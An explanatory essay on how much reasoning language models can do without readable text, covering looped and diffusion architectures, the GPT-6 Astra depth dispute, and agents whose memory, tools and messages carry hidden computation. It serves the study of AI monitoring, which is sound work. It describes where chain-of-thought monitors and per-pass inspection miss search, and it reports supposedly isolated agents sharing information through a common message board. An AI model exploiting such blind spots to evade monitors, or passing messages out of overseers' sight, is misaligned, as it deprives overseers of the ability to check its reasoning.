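GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, and it succeeded half the time on tasks for which o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, writes about 1,500 tokens of reasoning. The twenty-line search in the number game would take a few hundred tokens, so a newer model may need no written search for a task that an older model could solve only with a written search of that size. GPT-5.5 might solve such a task with an amortised policy, by searching inside a pass, or by remembering the answer, and its time horizon doesn't show which.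 The result also doesn't show that one pass contains 1,500 dependent steps, because much of a reasoning trace is ordinary phrasing and repetition.

Gould and colleagues estimated that the horizon doubles every 373 days, with an uncertainty interval of 167 to 691 days. Their median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was a horizon of more than seven minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Progress has already been faster than they forecast. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up from September 2026, reports a result in line with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes on mathematics.

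### Where the gains since GPT-4 came from

For software tasks in which models can reason in writing and use tools, the time horizon has doubled every 182 days, about half the doubling time of 373 days for tasks done without written reasoning. The data in *Think Fast* end roughly three years after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Over three years, the slower rate gives about three doublings, or a factor of eight, and the faster rate gives six, or a factor of 64. By this rough estimate, improvements within each forward pass account for half of the doublings, and the rest came from what happens across passes, such as longer traces, training that rewards using them well, and tools.

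This division is uncertain. The two rates come from different kinds of tasks, and the interval for the 373-day estimate extends down to 167 days, which is below 182, so the data don't rule out equal rates. Better passes can also help more on long tasks than on short ones. If a task requires 100 steps in a row to go right, raising each step's reliability from 98% to 99% raises the chance of finishing from 13% to 37%. Some of the apparent gain from the loop may therefore come from the passes inside it.

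Ordinary pretraining seems to be one source of the improvement within passes. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models reason better without written steps when their base models have lower perplexity, and that some architecture changes also improve this ability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also reports a strong correlation between perplexity and ability without written reasoning. A developer who only wants better text prediction may therefore also get a model that needs to write less down. The UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of models are consistent with this.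 Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### What the minutes measure

A person may need three minutes for something that a model simply remembers. Ryan Greenblatt, who also worked on Redwood's depth measure, checked for this in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. On well-known sets of competition problems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 80–90% correctly without written reasoning, and did no worse on the harder ones, which suggests that it had memorised answers. Greenblatt therefore collected 907 problems that were less likely to have appeared in training together with their answers. On these, the model's success rate fell smoothly as the problems got harder. It solved about half of those with estimated times of three to four minutes, including one that asks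 how many ways there are to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. (There are 105.)

The human times are also estimates. Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each of his problems would take a typical AIME qualifier, who is a strong high-school student. If every estimate were double the true time, the true horizon would be half as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that differ between easy and hard tasks could distort both.

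A measured horizon is best read as a lower bound, because a model can do better with a different prompt. In Greenblatt's experiments, Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the problems when it answered immediately, and 51% when the prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem. Repeating the problem five times helped just as much, and so did adding 300 words of placeholder Latin. For models able to benefit, repeating the problem lengthened the horizon by about 30%, about as much as the overall trend adds in five months.

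Filler tokens probably help by giving the network more room for intermediate results. Each extra token has its own vector in every layer, where the network can store these results, and the final position can read them through attention. The extra work runs in parallel, so it hardly affects the depth of the computation, which grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler tokens. Claude 3 Opus was the first to show a measurable benefit in Greenblatt's tests, so the ability had existed for well over a year before he found it.

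Some tests without written reasoning also allow more than one pass, as Kurtulush's 32-token limit did.

### Counting dependent steps directly

A three-minute task can consist of many small steps that a network does in parallel, or of a few steps that must be done in order. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tests sequential steps with chained facts. For example, to name the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death, a model has to recall that he died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Models had to answer immediately, though Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro had filler tokens in their prompts.

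| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four facts, all the models scored at or near chance, including the newest, from late 2025. Gemini's result is less certain because its reasoning cannot be switched off. The test counted an answer as wrong if any reasoning came back with it, but some reasoning might have gone unreported. Recalling the facts was also part of the difficulty. When the prompt contained lookup tables for every step and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 made no mistakes on chains of two or three and solved more than 75% of chains of four.

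Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used star graphs to remove the need for factual knowledge. In these graphs, several chains of equal length lead outwards from a central node. The prompt lists the connections and gives the node at the end of one chain, and the model has to name the first node on that chain. The beginnings of the chains look alike, so the model has to connect the far end with the centre. Training rewards only the final answer.

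A small eight-layer transformer trained from scratch learned to search three steps ahead without writing the steps out. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five steps, and GPT-5.4 managed seven with only a few examples in its prompt. These limits are generous, because a model passed at a given number of steps if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of chains. Models trained directly on six or more steps never did better than guessing, but some that had trained on five could then handle up to eight. Models that Xu and colleagues taught to write out the steps solved graphs with 20 steps, the most tested, after only 20 training updates.

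The limit therefore seems to come mainly from the difficulty of discovering the method when training rewards only the final answer. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers trained on a mix of short and long problems learned to carry out at least 15 steps in one forward pass. Changing the training could thus raise the limit without making the network deeper.

The experiment also gives some evidence of what happens inside the pass. When the small transformer succeeded with three or more chains, its attention concentrated on the target's chain and moved back along it towards the centre, layer by layer. This follows a single chain without comparing alternatives, so a per-pass certificate could still be true of such a network. When the transformer failed with three or more chains, its attention was spread about evenly over all of them.

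*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) examined passes in the middle of written reasoning and found that a model's internal vectors generally contained only limited information about the next eight tokens. Longer foresight appeared only in tasks with a regular pattern, such as determining whether a count is odd or even. On less regular tasks, the model apparently works out much of its reasoning as it writes.

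### Whether a bound in the thousands rules anything out

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving doubts that depth bounds of this size offer much protection. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes his response to the argument that a model is safe if it writes a token every so often and runs only a low-depth circuit in between. Irving had asked experts on circuit complexity, who agreed that a bound is useful only when it is very low. He called one in the hundreds "a fake bound". The post takes this to mean hundreds of layers and finds the general point plausible.

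The number game supports Irving. A circuit that tries all 3,888 sequences at once needs at most two steps for each of the three arithmetic operations, two to compare each result with the target, and 12 to combine the comparisons. That makes about 20 steps, while the bound for Gemma 3 1B is 4,490. Even a search with 200 rounds of this depth, each depending on the one before, would fit under the bound. Gemma's depth is therefore no reason to think it can't run such a search, though this doesn't show that it does.

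Depth is also a poor guide to how ability has grown. Pachocki has said that OpenAI's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth, but the trend in *Think Fast* implies that the horizon without written reasoning grew about eightfold in the three years after GPT-4. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the same study's experiments on open models suggest that 1.3 times as many layers are enough to double the horizon, though several confounders make this figure unreliable. If it were correct, Redwood's projected 22% annual growth in depth could by itself double the horizon about every 16 months.

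The star graphs show, by contrast, that a trained network can fall far short of its bound. Redwood's formula gives a depth of about 5,000 for Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, yet fine-tuning got the model to only five planning steps. These test results are reassuring about current models, but better training could change them.

How low a bound must be also depends on what the model would have to work out unseen. The same post cites a rough estimate by Joey Yudelson that doubling a model's ability to evade monitors on one benchmark would take six to eight times as many layers, compared with 1.3 times for the general horizon. Any fixed threshold also needs a rule for counting serial operations. Fabien Roger has proposed that a model no longer relies mainly on text if it can run more than 100,000 of them without passing through readable words. He counts about 400 operations in a pass of GPT-3,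 so the threshold would allow 250 passes in a row. Redwood's formula gives GPT-3 a depth of about 8,000, which would allow only 12 passes.

The ratio between two designs' depths depends much less on the counting rule than the depths themselves do. If a model replaced 1,500 readable tokens with 1,500 internal vectors fed from one pass to the next, its opaque serial depth would rise about 1,500-fold under either definition. Redwood argues for tracking depth mainly because of jumps like this, and Irving's objection doesn't undermine that use. The objection does show that a low depth can't replace a per-pass certificate, because a few thousand steps are enough for many searches that could be ruled out only by inspecting the network.

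## Architectures that loop without writing text

An ordinary language model writes a token after every pass through its layers, so it is clear what a per-pass certificate covers. Some newer designs feed vectors back into the network in place of tokens, run the same layers several times before each token, or revise a whole block of text at once. These networks can repeat a computation without writing anything final in between, so an inspector first has to decide how much of that computation counts as one pass.

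### Feeding the last vector back in

An ordinary model turns its final vector into probabilities, picks a token and starts the next pass from that token. Coconut, a method from researchers at Meta (2024), lets the model skip the token:

1. The model reads the question as usual, and the last layer produces a final vector.
2. The software puts this vector at the next position in the sequence, where a token's vector would normally go.
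3. The network runs again and produces another final vector, which becomes the next input.
4. After several rounds, the model goes back to writing tokens and gives its answer.

A pass is still one run through all the layers, so a certificate for a single pass means the same thing as before. But an operator can no longer log what goes from one pass to the next as text. A token also carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 1,000 16-bit numbers can hold 16,000. That is enough for dozens of partial solutions to the number game, each with a score, though a trained network may not use the space that way.

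Opaque serial depth, the longest chain of operations between readable points, grows with every vector the software feeds back. Redwood Research calculates it by multiplying the depth of one pass by the number of latent steps, which produce a vector instead of a token. If one pass has a depth of 2,000, 50 latent steps bring the total to 100,000.

Writing tokens alongside the vectors does not prevent this growth. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes a design from August 2026, the full-bandwidth transformer, that writes a token after every pass but also mixes the previous final vector into the next input. Information can therefore travel through the vectors across the whole text without passing through a token. In a test with a one-billion-parameter model, this feedback shortened the written reasoning on mathematics problems without reducing accuracy, which is consistent with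 some of the work having moved into the vectors. The effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions, and they did not check whether extra layers would have shortened the reasoning just as much.

### Repeating layers before each token

A looped transformer puts the repetition inside the network. The best-known example is Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built for *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has only eight layers, and it produces a token as follows:

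1. Two opening layers process the text so far.
2. Four middle layers receive the result, together with a state made of random numbers, and compute a new state.
3. The same four layers receive the new state, again with the output of the opening layers, and repeat the process as many times as the operator has chosen.
4. Two closing layers turn the last state into next-token probabilities.

With 32 loops, the text goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The middle layers receive the processed text again in every loop because many step-by-step methods need their data at each step. Gradient descent, for example, improves a guess by repeatedly checking it against the data.

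Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training so that the model would work with different amounts of computation. On school science questions, it scored 49.1% with the fewest loops they report and 69.9% with the most. According to Raschka, its performance on a test of everyday common sense mostly levelled off after about eight loops, while its performance on school mathematics and programming improved with more.

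Later looped models repeat more layers fewer times:

| Model | Layers stored | Loops | Layers run per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 8 | 32 | 132 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |

Looping mainly saves memory in Nanbeige, which stores 22 layers but does the computation of 44. Its developers found that a third loop improved the model too little to be worth adding.

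"One pass" could now mean one trip through the repeated layers or everything the network does before it produces a token. If an inspector finds no search in Huginn's four middle layers, repeating them might still carry out a search, just as a lookup table that contains no search can run a chess engine when it is applied repeatedly. A certificate covering everything up to the next token would rule this out, but it would have to specify the number of loops, because a finding for eight loops does not cover the same weights at 64.

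Redwood Research calculates the total depth of this design by multiplying the depth of one loop by the number of loops. Looping also weakens part of Ivan Vendrov's argument that training is unlikely to produce search inside a pass. A looped transformer can use the same weights for every round of a search, so it has to learn the method only once. Geiping and colleagues hope that reasoning in vectors will let a model explore several directions at once, rather than one after another as in written reasoning.

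### Backtracking between loops

Because Huginn was trained with different numbers of loops, its closing layers can turn the state after any loop into a prediction. Cui and Ye (2026) used this to track the model's preferred answer over 30 loops in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*. They wrote 260 four-option questions and gave the model each one with the options in 25 different orders.

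One question was what starfish are classified as, given that they aren't fish. At first, the model gave all four options about the same probability. It then favoured "fish" for several loops before switching to "echinoderm", the correct answer.

Cui and Ye counted a reversal when one option led for at least three loops in a row, then a different option did the same and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of instances in which all the wrong options were plausible. The model was 34% more accurate on instances with a reversal than on the others. In 72% of the reversals, the model had switched away from the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, such as "fish" for a question about starfish. The model therefore seems to start with a quick match and correct it in later loops.

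The new answer was right in only 52% of reversals, so nearly half ended in another mistake. The 52% also suggests that the 34% is a relative difference, which would put the accuracy of the other instances at about 39%. A difference of 34 percentage points would put it at about 18%, which is worse than guessing among four options.

Cui and Ye did not test whether preventing reversals lowers accuracy. The model may reverse more often on questions it is better at, so the comparison does not show that reversing made it more accurate.

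They did change the questions, which gives better evidence about what the loops do. Predictions took 54% more loops to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. When none of the options was correct, the probability stayed spread out for all 30 loops. The alternatives therefore affect how long the network takes to reach an answer, as they would in a search.

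The study is good evidence that one small model revises its answers before writing a token, but weaker evidence that it searches, because it does not show that the network compares candidates. The even spread at the start could mean that the network is considering all the options, or just that a computation starting from random numbers has not yet begun to favor any of them. The prompt supplied the options, so the network did not have to generate any. Sandmann and colleagues also found that an ordinary chess network changes its answer partway through, so this behavior is not unique to looped models.

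Cui and Ye consider looped models unusually transparent because an observer can decode every state. However, decoding a state only shows the answer the model would give if it stopped looping there. The state may also contain information that later loops use but that the closing layers don't turn into a prediction. An experimenter could test whether the decoded part is all that matters by removing everything else and checking whether the model still works.

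### Revising a whole block of text at once

Researchers at Google DeepMind ran an experiment of this kind on a text diffusion model, which starts from random tokens and gradually turns them into an answer. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, studied a model adapted from Gemma 4 26B A4B, an ordinary language model. DiffusionGemma works like this:

1. The network processes the prompt once and stores the results.
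2. The software fills a canvas of 256 positions with random tokens.
3. The network processes the whole canvas and computes probabilities for every position. Each position can use information from later positions as well as earlier ones.
4. The software samples a token for each position. It keeps the tokens the network is fairly sure of and replaces the rest with random ones.
5. For each position, the software also averages the vectors of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. It passes these averages and the canvas to the next round.
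6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the predictions settle, at most 48 times. The finished canvas then becomes part of the prompt, and the software starts a new one.

The averages can carry alternatives that the canvas doesn't show. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, the canvas might contain only "cat", but the average vector contains some of both, so the next round can develop either one.

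One pass now means one revision of all 256 positions. A per-pass certificate could say that no single revision involves a search, but this would leave out whatever happens over the usual 12 to 16 revisions. Their opaque depth depends on whether a person can read what one round hands to the next:

| Model | Upper bound on opaque depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
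| DiffusionGemma, if the intermediate states are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last row assumes the maximum of 48 rounds. In normal use, the figure would be about a third as large.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the averages contain anything important besides a few likely tokens. At each position, they kept only the information about the eight most probable tokens, or about tokens with a probability above 3%. In both cases, DiffusionGemma did as well as before on programming, mathematics and science tests.

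Next, they used 800 prompts from real users to check what the surviving tokens were. With the 3% threshold, most were the token that ended up at that position, one with a similar meaning, or one that ended up nearby. Many of the eight most probable tokens made no sense, because late in the process the network is nearly certain of one token and the other seven are arbitrary. The threshold version thus supports the lower depth, because it keeps the model's full performance while passing on little besides recognisable guesses at the final text.

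This is stronger evidence of readability than Cui and Ye have for Huginn, because Engels and colleagues removed the rest of the information and the model still worked. In early observations, they also saw little sign of reasoning from one round to the next, which counts against an elaborate search over the rounds. But readable states don't necessarily show how the model gets from one state to the next. Every token can change in every round, and later text can influence earlier text. Engels and colleagues report initial evidence that the model sometimes reasons out of order.

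The result may not hold for other diffusion models. DiffusionGemma's design keeps its averages close to the vectors of real tokens. Engels and colleagues warn that a different design, or a lot of training that rewards only correct answers, could make the intermediate states much harder to read.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, a flagship model that it released later that week. The report relied on an anonymous source who knew about the model's development, according to Hashim (2026) in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in vectors that people can't read.

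The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Others worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) that other companies might go further even if OpenAI does not. He called for an industry standard with detailed technical specifications.

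Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of the computation graph for the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". A computation graph is the set of operations a network carries out and the dependencies between them. Pachocki and several of the critics had earlier put their names to the same paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which describes readable reasoning as a fragile opportunity for AI safety. Korbak and Balesni made statements similar to Pachocki's after the report about Astra.

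Pachocki did not say whether Astra loops. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him to the same statement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra does not mention loops or depth, and the training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not describe the architecture. OpenAI has therefore confirmed a limit on depth but not how Astra's layers are arranged. Kahn reports that OpenAI limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which goes further than the words he quotes from Pachocki.

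More specific claims about Astra's architecture are inferences. Raschka thinks Astra probably loops, because the technique has worked in research and an insider reported it. But he points out that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with twice as many ordinary layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra uses three or four loops, assuming the network without its loops is somewhat shallower than GPT-4.

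If the statement is accurate, Astra's depth is unremarkable. At the growth rate Redwood Research projects for ordinary transformers, depth would double in about three and a half years, the time between the releases of GPT-4 and Astra. A 32-layer network run twice is also no deeper than a 64-layer network run once.

Greenblatt accepted that the figure was useful but asked whether OpenAI has set the number of loops low for now and could raise it later. Making an ordinary transformer deeper requires training a new one, which is slow and expensive. A company might instead train a looped transformer with few loops and add more later with little or no further training. Huginn can use 64 loops, far more than it usually had in training. The experience with Nanbeige suggests that extra loops may not be worth the extra compute in larger models, but nobody has published a test at Astra's scale.

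Raschka notes that a looped transformer can still write a full reasoning trace, with more computation before each token. Press coverage made looping sound more drastic than it is. Kahn writes that the final answer is the model's only natural-language output, and cites studies in which looped models did as well as ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka describes a September 2026 comparison that gave both kinds of model the same computation per token, size and memory, and estimated a saving of 6.8% to 18% in training.

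OpenAI does report that Astra's written reasoning is less informative to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear but thinks greater depth may be a significant part of it. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki gives three other reasons for the general decline:

- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which developers have to supervise.
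- They have become better at controlling their own reasoning.
- Better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything down.

The third reason is compatible with Redwood's view, since a deeper network could also do more without writing text. The essay does not describe Astra's architecture, so readers cannot tell from it how much depth contributed.

### When later loops feed earlier ones

Pachocki's figure could refer to the depth of the computation for one token or for a whole answer. In an ordinary transformer, the opaque depth is the same either way, because each token ends the chain of opaque computation. In some looped transformers, the two depths differ enormously because of how the models store their intermediate results.

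The cache holds the stored results for earlier positions. In an ordinary transformer, layer 10 at a new position reads only the entries that layer 10 stored at earlier positions. It cannot read what layer 40 stored, so information from the top of the network gets back to the bottom only through the written token.

A looped transformer has the same restriction if each loop keeps its own cache, so that the third loop reads only what the third loop stored. Separate caches take a lot of memory, however. For example, Nanbeige's 22 layers, run twice, need as much cache as 44 ordinary layers. Its developers tried sharing one cache between the two loops, which halved the memory but made the model worse, so they released the version with separate caches.

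Geiping and colleagues say their design supports cache sharing. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but can store the results of only five. Loops 1 to 5 fill the five slots, then loops 6 to 10 overwrite them. The next token's first loop reads the first slot, which holds results from the previous token's sixth loop. The new token's sixth loop builds on these results and stores its output in the same slot for the token after that.

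Each token can thus add five loops to the chain. Over 1,000 tokens, the chain could reach about 5,000 loops without passing through written text, although each token gets at most ten loops. The model still has to write tokens to continue the computation, but the tokens do not have to contain the results.

An inspector could certify the computation before each token on its own if the caches were separate. But with a shared cache, the loops for one token can continue a computation from the previous token, so a search could run through an entire answer even if the loops for any single token did not amount to a search.

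There is no public evidence that Astra shares its cache in this way. If it did, Pachocki's statement could still be true of each token, but the opaque depth of a long answer would be far more than twice GPT-4's.

A forum user who raised this possibility also tested how many steps of arithmetic models can do without writing them down. Each prompt gives starting values for four variables and a random series of instructions, such as b = b − d followed by d = a + 1. The model must reply with only the final value of one variable. Every line ends with a cue to think about the new value, which gives the network a place to store it. The user checked that the models had used no reasoning tokens.

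Before its success rate fell to 50%, Astra could handle about four times as many steps as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and about seven times as many as GPT-4. The tester then found that Astra could predict some results without doing every step by using statistical patterns, such as the fact that division tends to produce small numbers. To prevent this, one new version of the test used only swaps between variables, and another used addition, subtraction and exclusive or, an operation on binary digits. All the models scored lower, but Astra still led the others by a factor of about three.

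If the number of steps rose in proportion to depth, a network at most twice as deep as GPT-4 should complete at most twice as many steps. Something besides the depth that Pachocki reported must therefore explain the lead. One possibility is a shared cache. Because the prompt presents the steps in order, each position could continue from where the previous one stopped.

Better training is another possible explanation. In the star-graph experiments by Xu and colleagues, the number of unwritten steps seemed to depend more on what the model had learned than on how many layers it had. A network can also shorten some of these tasks by working in parallel, for example by combining swaps in pairs in the shuffled-cups game. The test shows that Astra can do more arithmetic without writing than the other models tested, but it doesn't distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI could resolve this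 by publishing how many loops Astra runs, if any, and which of them share a cache.

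## Case reports from deployed agents

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop of actions and observations, such as moves in a game or searches on the web. Developers usually call this program a harness, another word for a scaffold. The result of one forward pass can reach a later one through the model's own text, and also through notes, tool calls, summaries that replace the agent's history, and messages from other agents. OpenAI has not said how GPT-6 Astra's layers are arranged, but ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs reasoning benchmarks, has published the model's scores in two harnesses.

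### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games. Players get no instructions, so they have to find out what the controls do and what the goal is by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with a human baseline, so a low score can mean unsolved levels or wasteful play. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on games that are not public, for these harnesses:

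- The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model chooses which notes to carry forward as it plays.
- The provider adapter uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations, which developers call compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Adapter's lead in points |
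|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The headline comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, uses the best score from each column and so mixes two effort settings. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. Each score comes from a single run under ARC Prize's testing policy, so the small differences within the adapter column mean little. But the adapter scores more than 35 points higher at every setting, which is hard to attribute to chance.

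More computation does not explain the adapter's better results. The adapter cost less at every setting ($17,332 against $26,098 at maximum effort), and it used 49% fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of game and effort that Astra solved in both harnesses. Tools are also an unlikely explanation, because ARC Prize does not let models run code in these tests unless it states otherwise.

OpenAI had already studied the difference with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). At that time, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action but kept its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3%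 to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI set its limit at 175,000 tokens instead of characters, but this made little difference because most of the text is grids in which each character is one token.

OpenAI did not publish separate scores for preserved reasoning and compaction, and ARC Prize's adapter also combines them, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the gain. The bottom row of the table, for an effort setting of "none", does not resolve this. The model scored 96.7% with the adapter in those runs, and if it did no reasoning, it had none to preserve. But the software developer Simon Willison, who tried the other five effort settings, notes that Astra does not support "none" (Willison, 2026), so it is uncertain what the model did.

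In the standard harness, the score rises from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, but in the adapter it hardly changes. This fits OpenAI's explanation, because a model that loses its reasoning has to work out the game again before each move and so benefits from more time to think. A model that keeps its reasoning can build on it instead. The adapter scores are also near 100%, so they would have little room to rise even if that explanation were wrong.

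Newer models show a similar gap. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% with a provider adapter, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. The choice of harness can change which model comes out ahead. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2%, which is below GPT-6.2 Astra's score with its adapter.

The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the harness too much credit. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same two features and scored only 38.3%, although on the public games, which ARC Prize considers harder. The adapter also contains no knowledge of the games, unlike some harnesses. In a test reported by The Decoder, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a hand-crafted harness of that kind, and it scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

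Astra has the same weights in both harnesses, so a per-pass certificate would hold equally in both. The comparison measures how much Astra's play depends on information carried from earlier passes to later ones. It does not show that this information is part of a search, because remembering that the red button rotates a wheel would help even a player who never compares two plans.

Astra's moves don't show whether it searched. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people. Astra evidently didn't try out many plans on the board. It may have compared plans in its reasoning, or it may have worked out the rules and then applied an amortised policy. ARC Prize publishes replays of the moves but can't see the preserved reasoning,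 so it can't tell which.

### What notes, tools and messages carry

OpenAI describes the private reasoning as messages that the model writes before it replies or calls a tool. Customers can't see these reasoning traces, but OpenAI can log them. Notes are easier for outsiders to study. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand that the model made up as it played. One plan reads `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms.

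A forward pass that takes this note as input and produces the first step does not have to choose anything. Someone inspecting that pass would find a network following an instruction. The note does not show whether the plan was the best of several or the only one the model thought of, because it does not record what happened before the model wrote the plan down.

A model with tools can move the search entirely outside the network. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a more elaborate harness called PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run its own code. In one maze game with guards and patrols, it first wrote a program called `maze_solver.py`, then one for combat and one to model the patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what it observed. In other games it wrote search algorithms and planners.

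When a program of this kind finds a route, the computer generates and compares the alternatives, and the model receives only the result. The forward passes that write the program and read its output need not search for a route themselves. Inspecting the harness beforehand would not reveal the search, because the agent has not yet written the program. To detect such a search, an operator has to log the files the agent creates and the commands it runs.

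Small models can work this way too. ARC Prize gave its first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 to a system by Tufa Labs in which a small open model plays by writing Python in an interactive session. The harness turns the state of the game into Python variables. The model reasons, runs code, takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. The session keeps its variables between commands, so it could store a list of untried options for the whole game without the list ever appearing in the model's prompt.

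Memory can also be a full record that the agent consults. According to Faisal, the winning entry in ARC Prize's 2026 paper competition gives a model the complete history of what it saw and did and lets it search that history with code. The model may then read only a few lines in any one pass. An overseer would need to know which lines the model looked up to reconstruct why it made a move.

When several agents work together, a message from one becomes part of the input to another. One agent might propose a proof, a second might find a gap in it, and a third might then try a different approach. Together they generate, evaluate and choose, but no single agent does all three, so someone who examined only one agent's passes, or even its whole trace, could miss the search. An operator also cannot assume that agents are separate just because they were designed to be. In August 2026, METR, an independent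 evaluator of AI systems, found that supposedly isolated agents had shared information through a common message board.

### An agent that decides when to clear its context

Compaction usually happens automatically when a conversation gets too long. Ma, Aster and colleagues (2026), in *Traverse*, trained an agent to decide for itself when to do it during long web searches. They started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model. The agent answers a question in three stages:

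1. It turns the question into a list of criteria, usually one for each clue, plus one for the format of the answer.
2. It searches the web and reads pages until it has a candidate answer.
3. It takes the role of a verifier and checks the candidate against each criterion, with further web searches if necessary. It then either accepts the answer or goes back to the second stage.

If the model goes back, it receives a list of the answers it has already proposed, what was wrong with them, and the criteria that remain unmet. This is a search over many passes, and the model decides when to stop.

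During the second and third stages, the agent can call a tool that clears its context. It must first write a new memory mₖ₊₁ of what is worth keeping, based on the question q, the history hₖ since the last reset and its existing memory mₖ. The next segment starts with only q and mₖ₊₁. A second tool lets the agent look up details in the stored memory.

After a reset, the agent's memory might record that a certain person was born in the wrong decade. Every later pass can then skip that candidate without evaluating it. The pages that led to the judgement are no longer in the context, so if it was wrong, nothing there would reveal the mistake. According to the theoretical work on summarised traces, a search needs only its current line and its open options to continue, but this agent has to identify these itself.

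To test whether it helps to let the agent choose the moment, Ma and colleagues built a version that writes a memory automatically when the context is 90% full. The same model writes the memory in the same format. They ran both on 185 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web:

| | Automatic | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over three attempts | 54.95% | 65.23% |
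| At least one of three attempts correct | 68.11% | 76.22% |
| Median turn of the first reset, in runs with a reset | 217 | 67 |
| Average number of turns per run | 112.2 | 217.7 |

The agent did about ten points better when it could choose, but it also took nearly twice as many turns, so some of the gain may come from searching for longer. The average automatic run ended after 112 turns, long before the typical first reset at turn 217, so many of those runs may have ended with an answer before their context was ever cleared. Ma and colleagues consider the longer searches part of the benefit, because an agent that can discard a bad start can explore more possibilities. That is plausible, but separating the two effects would require running both versions for the same number of turns.

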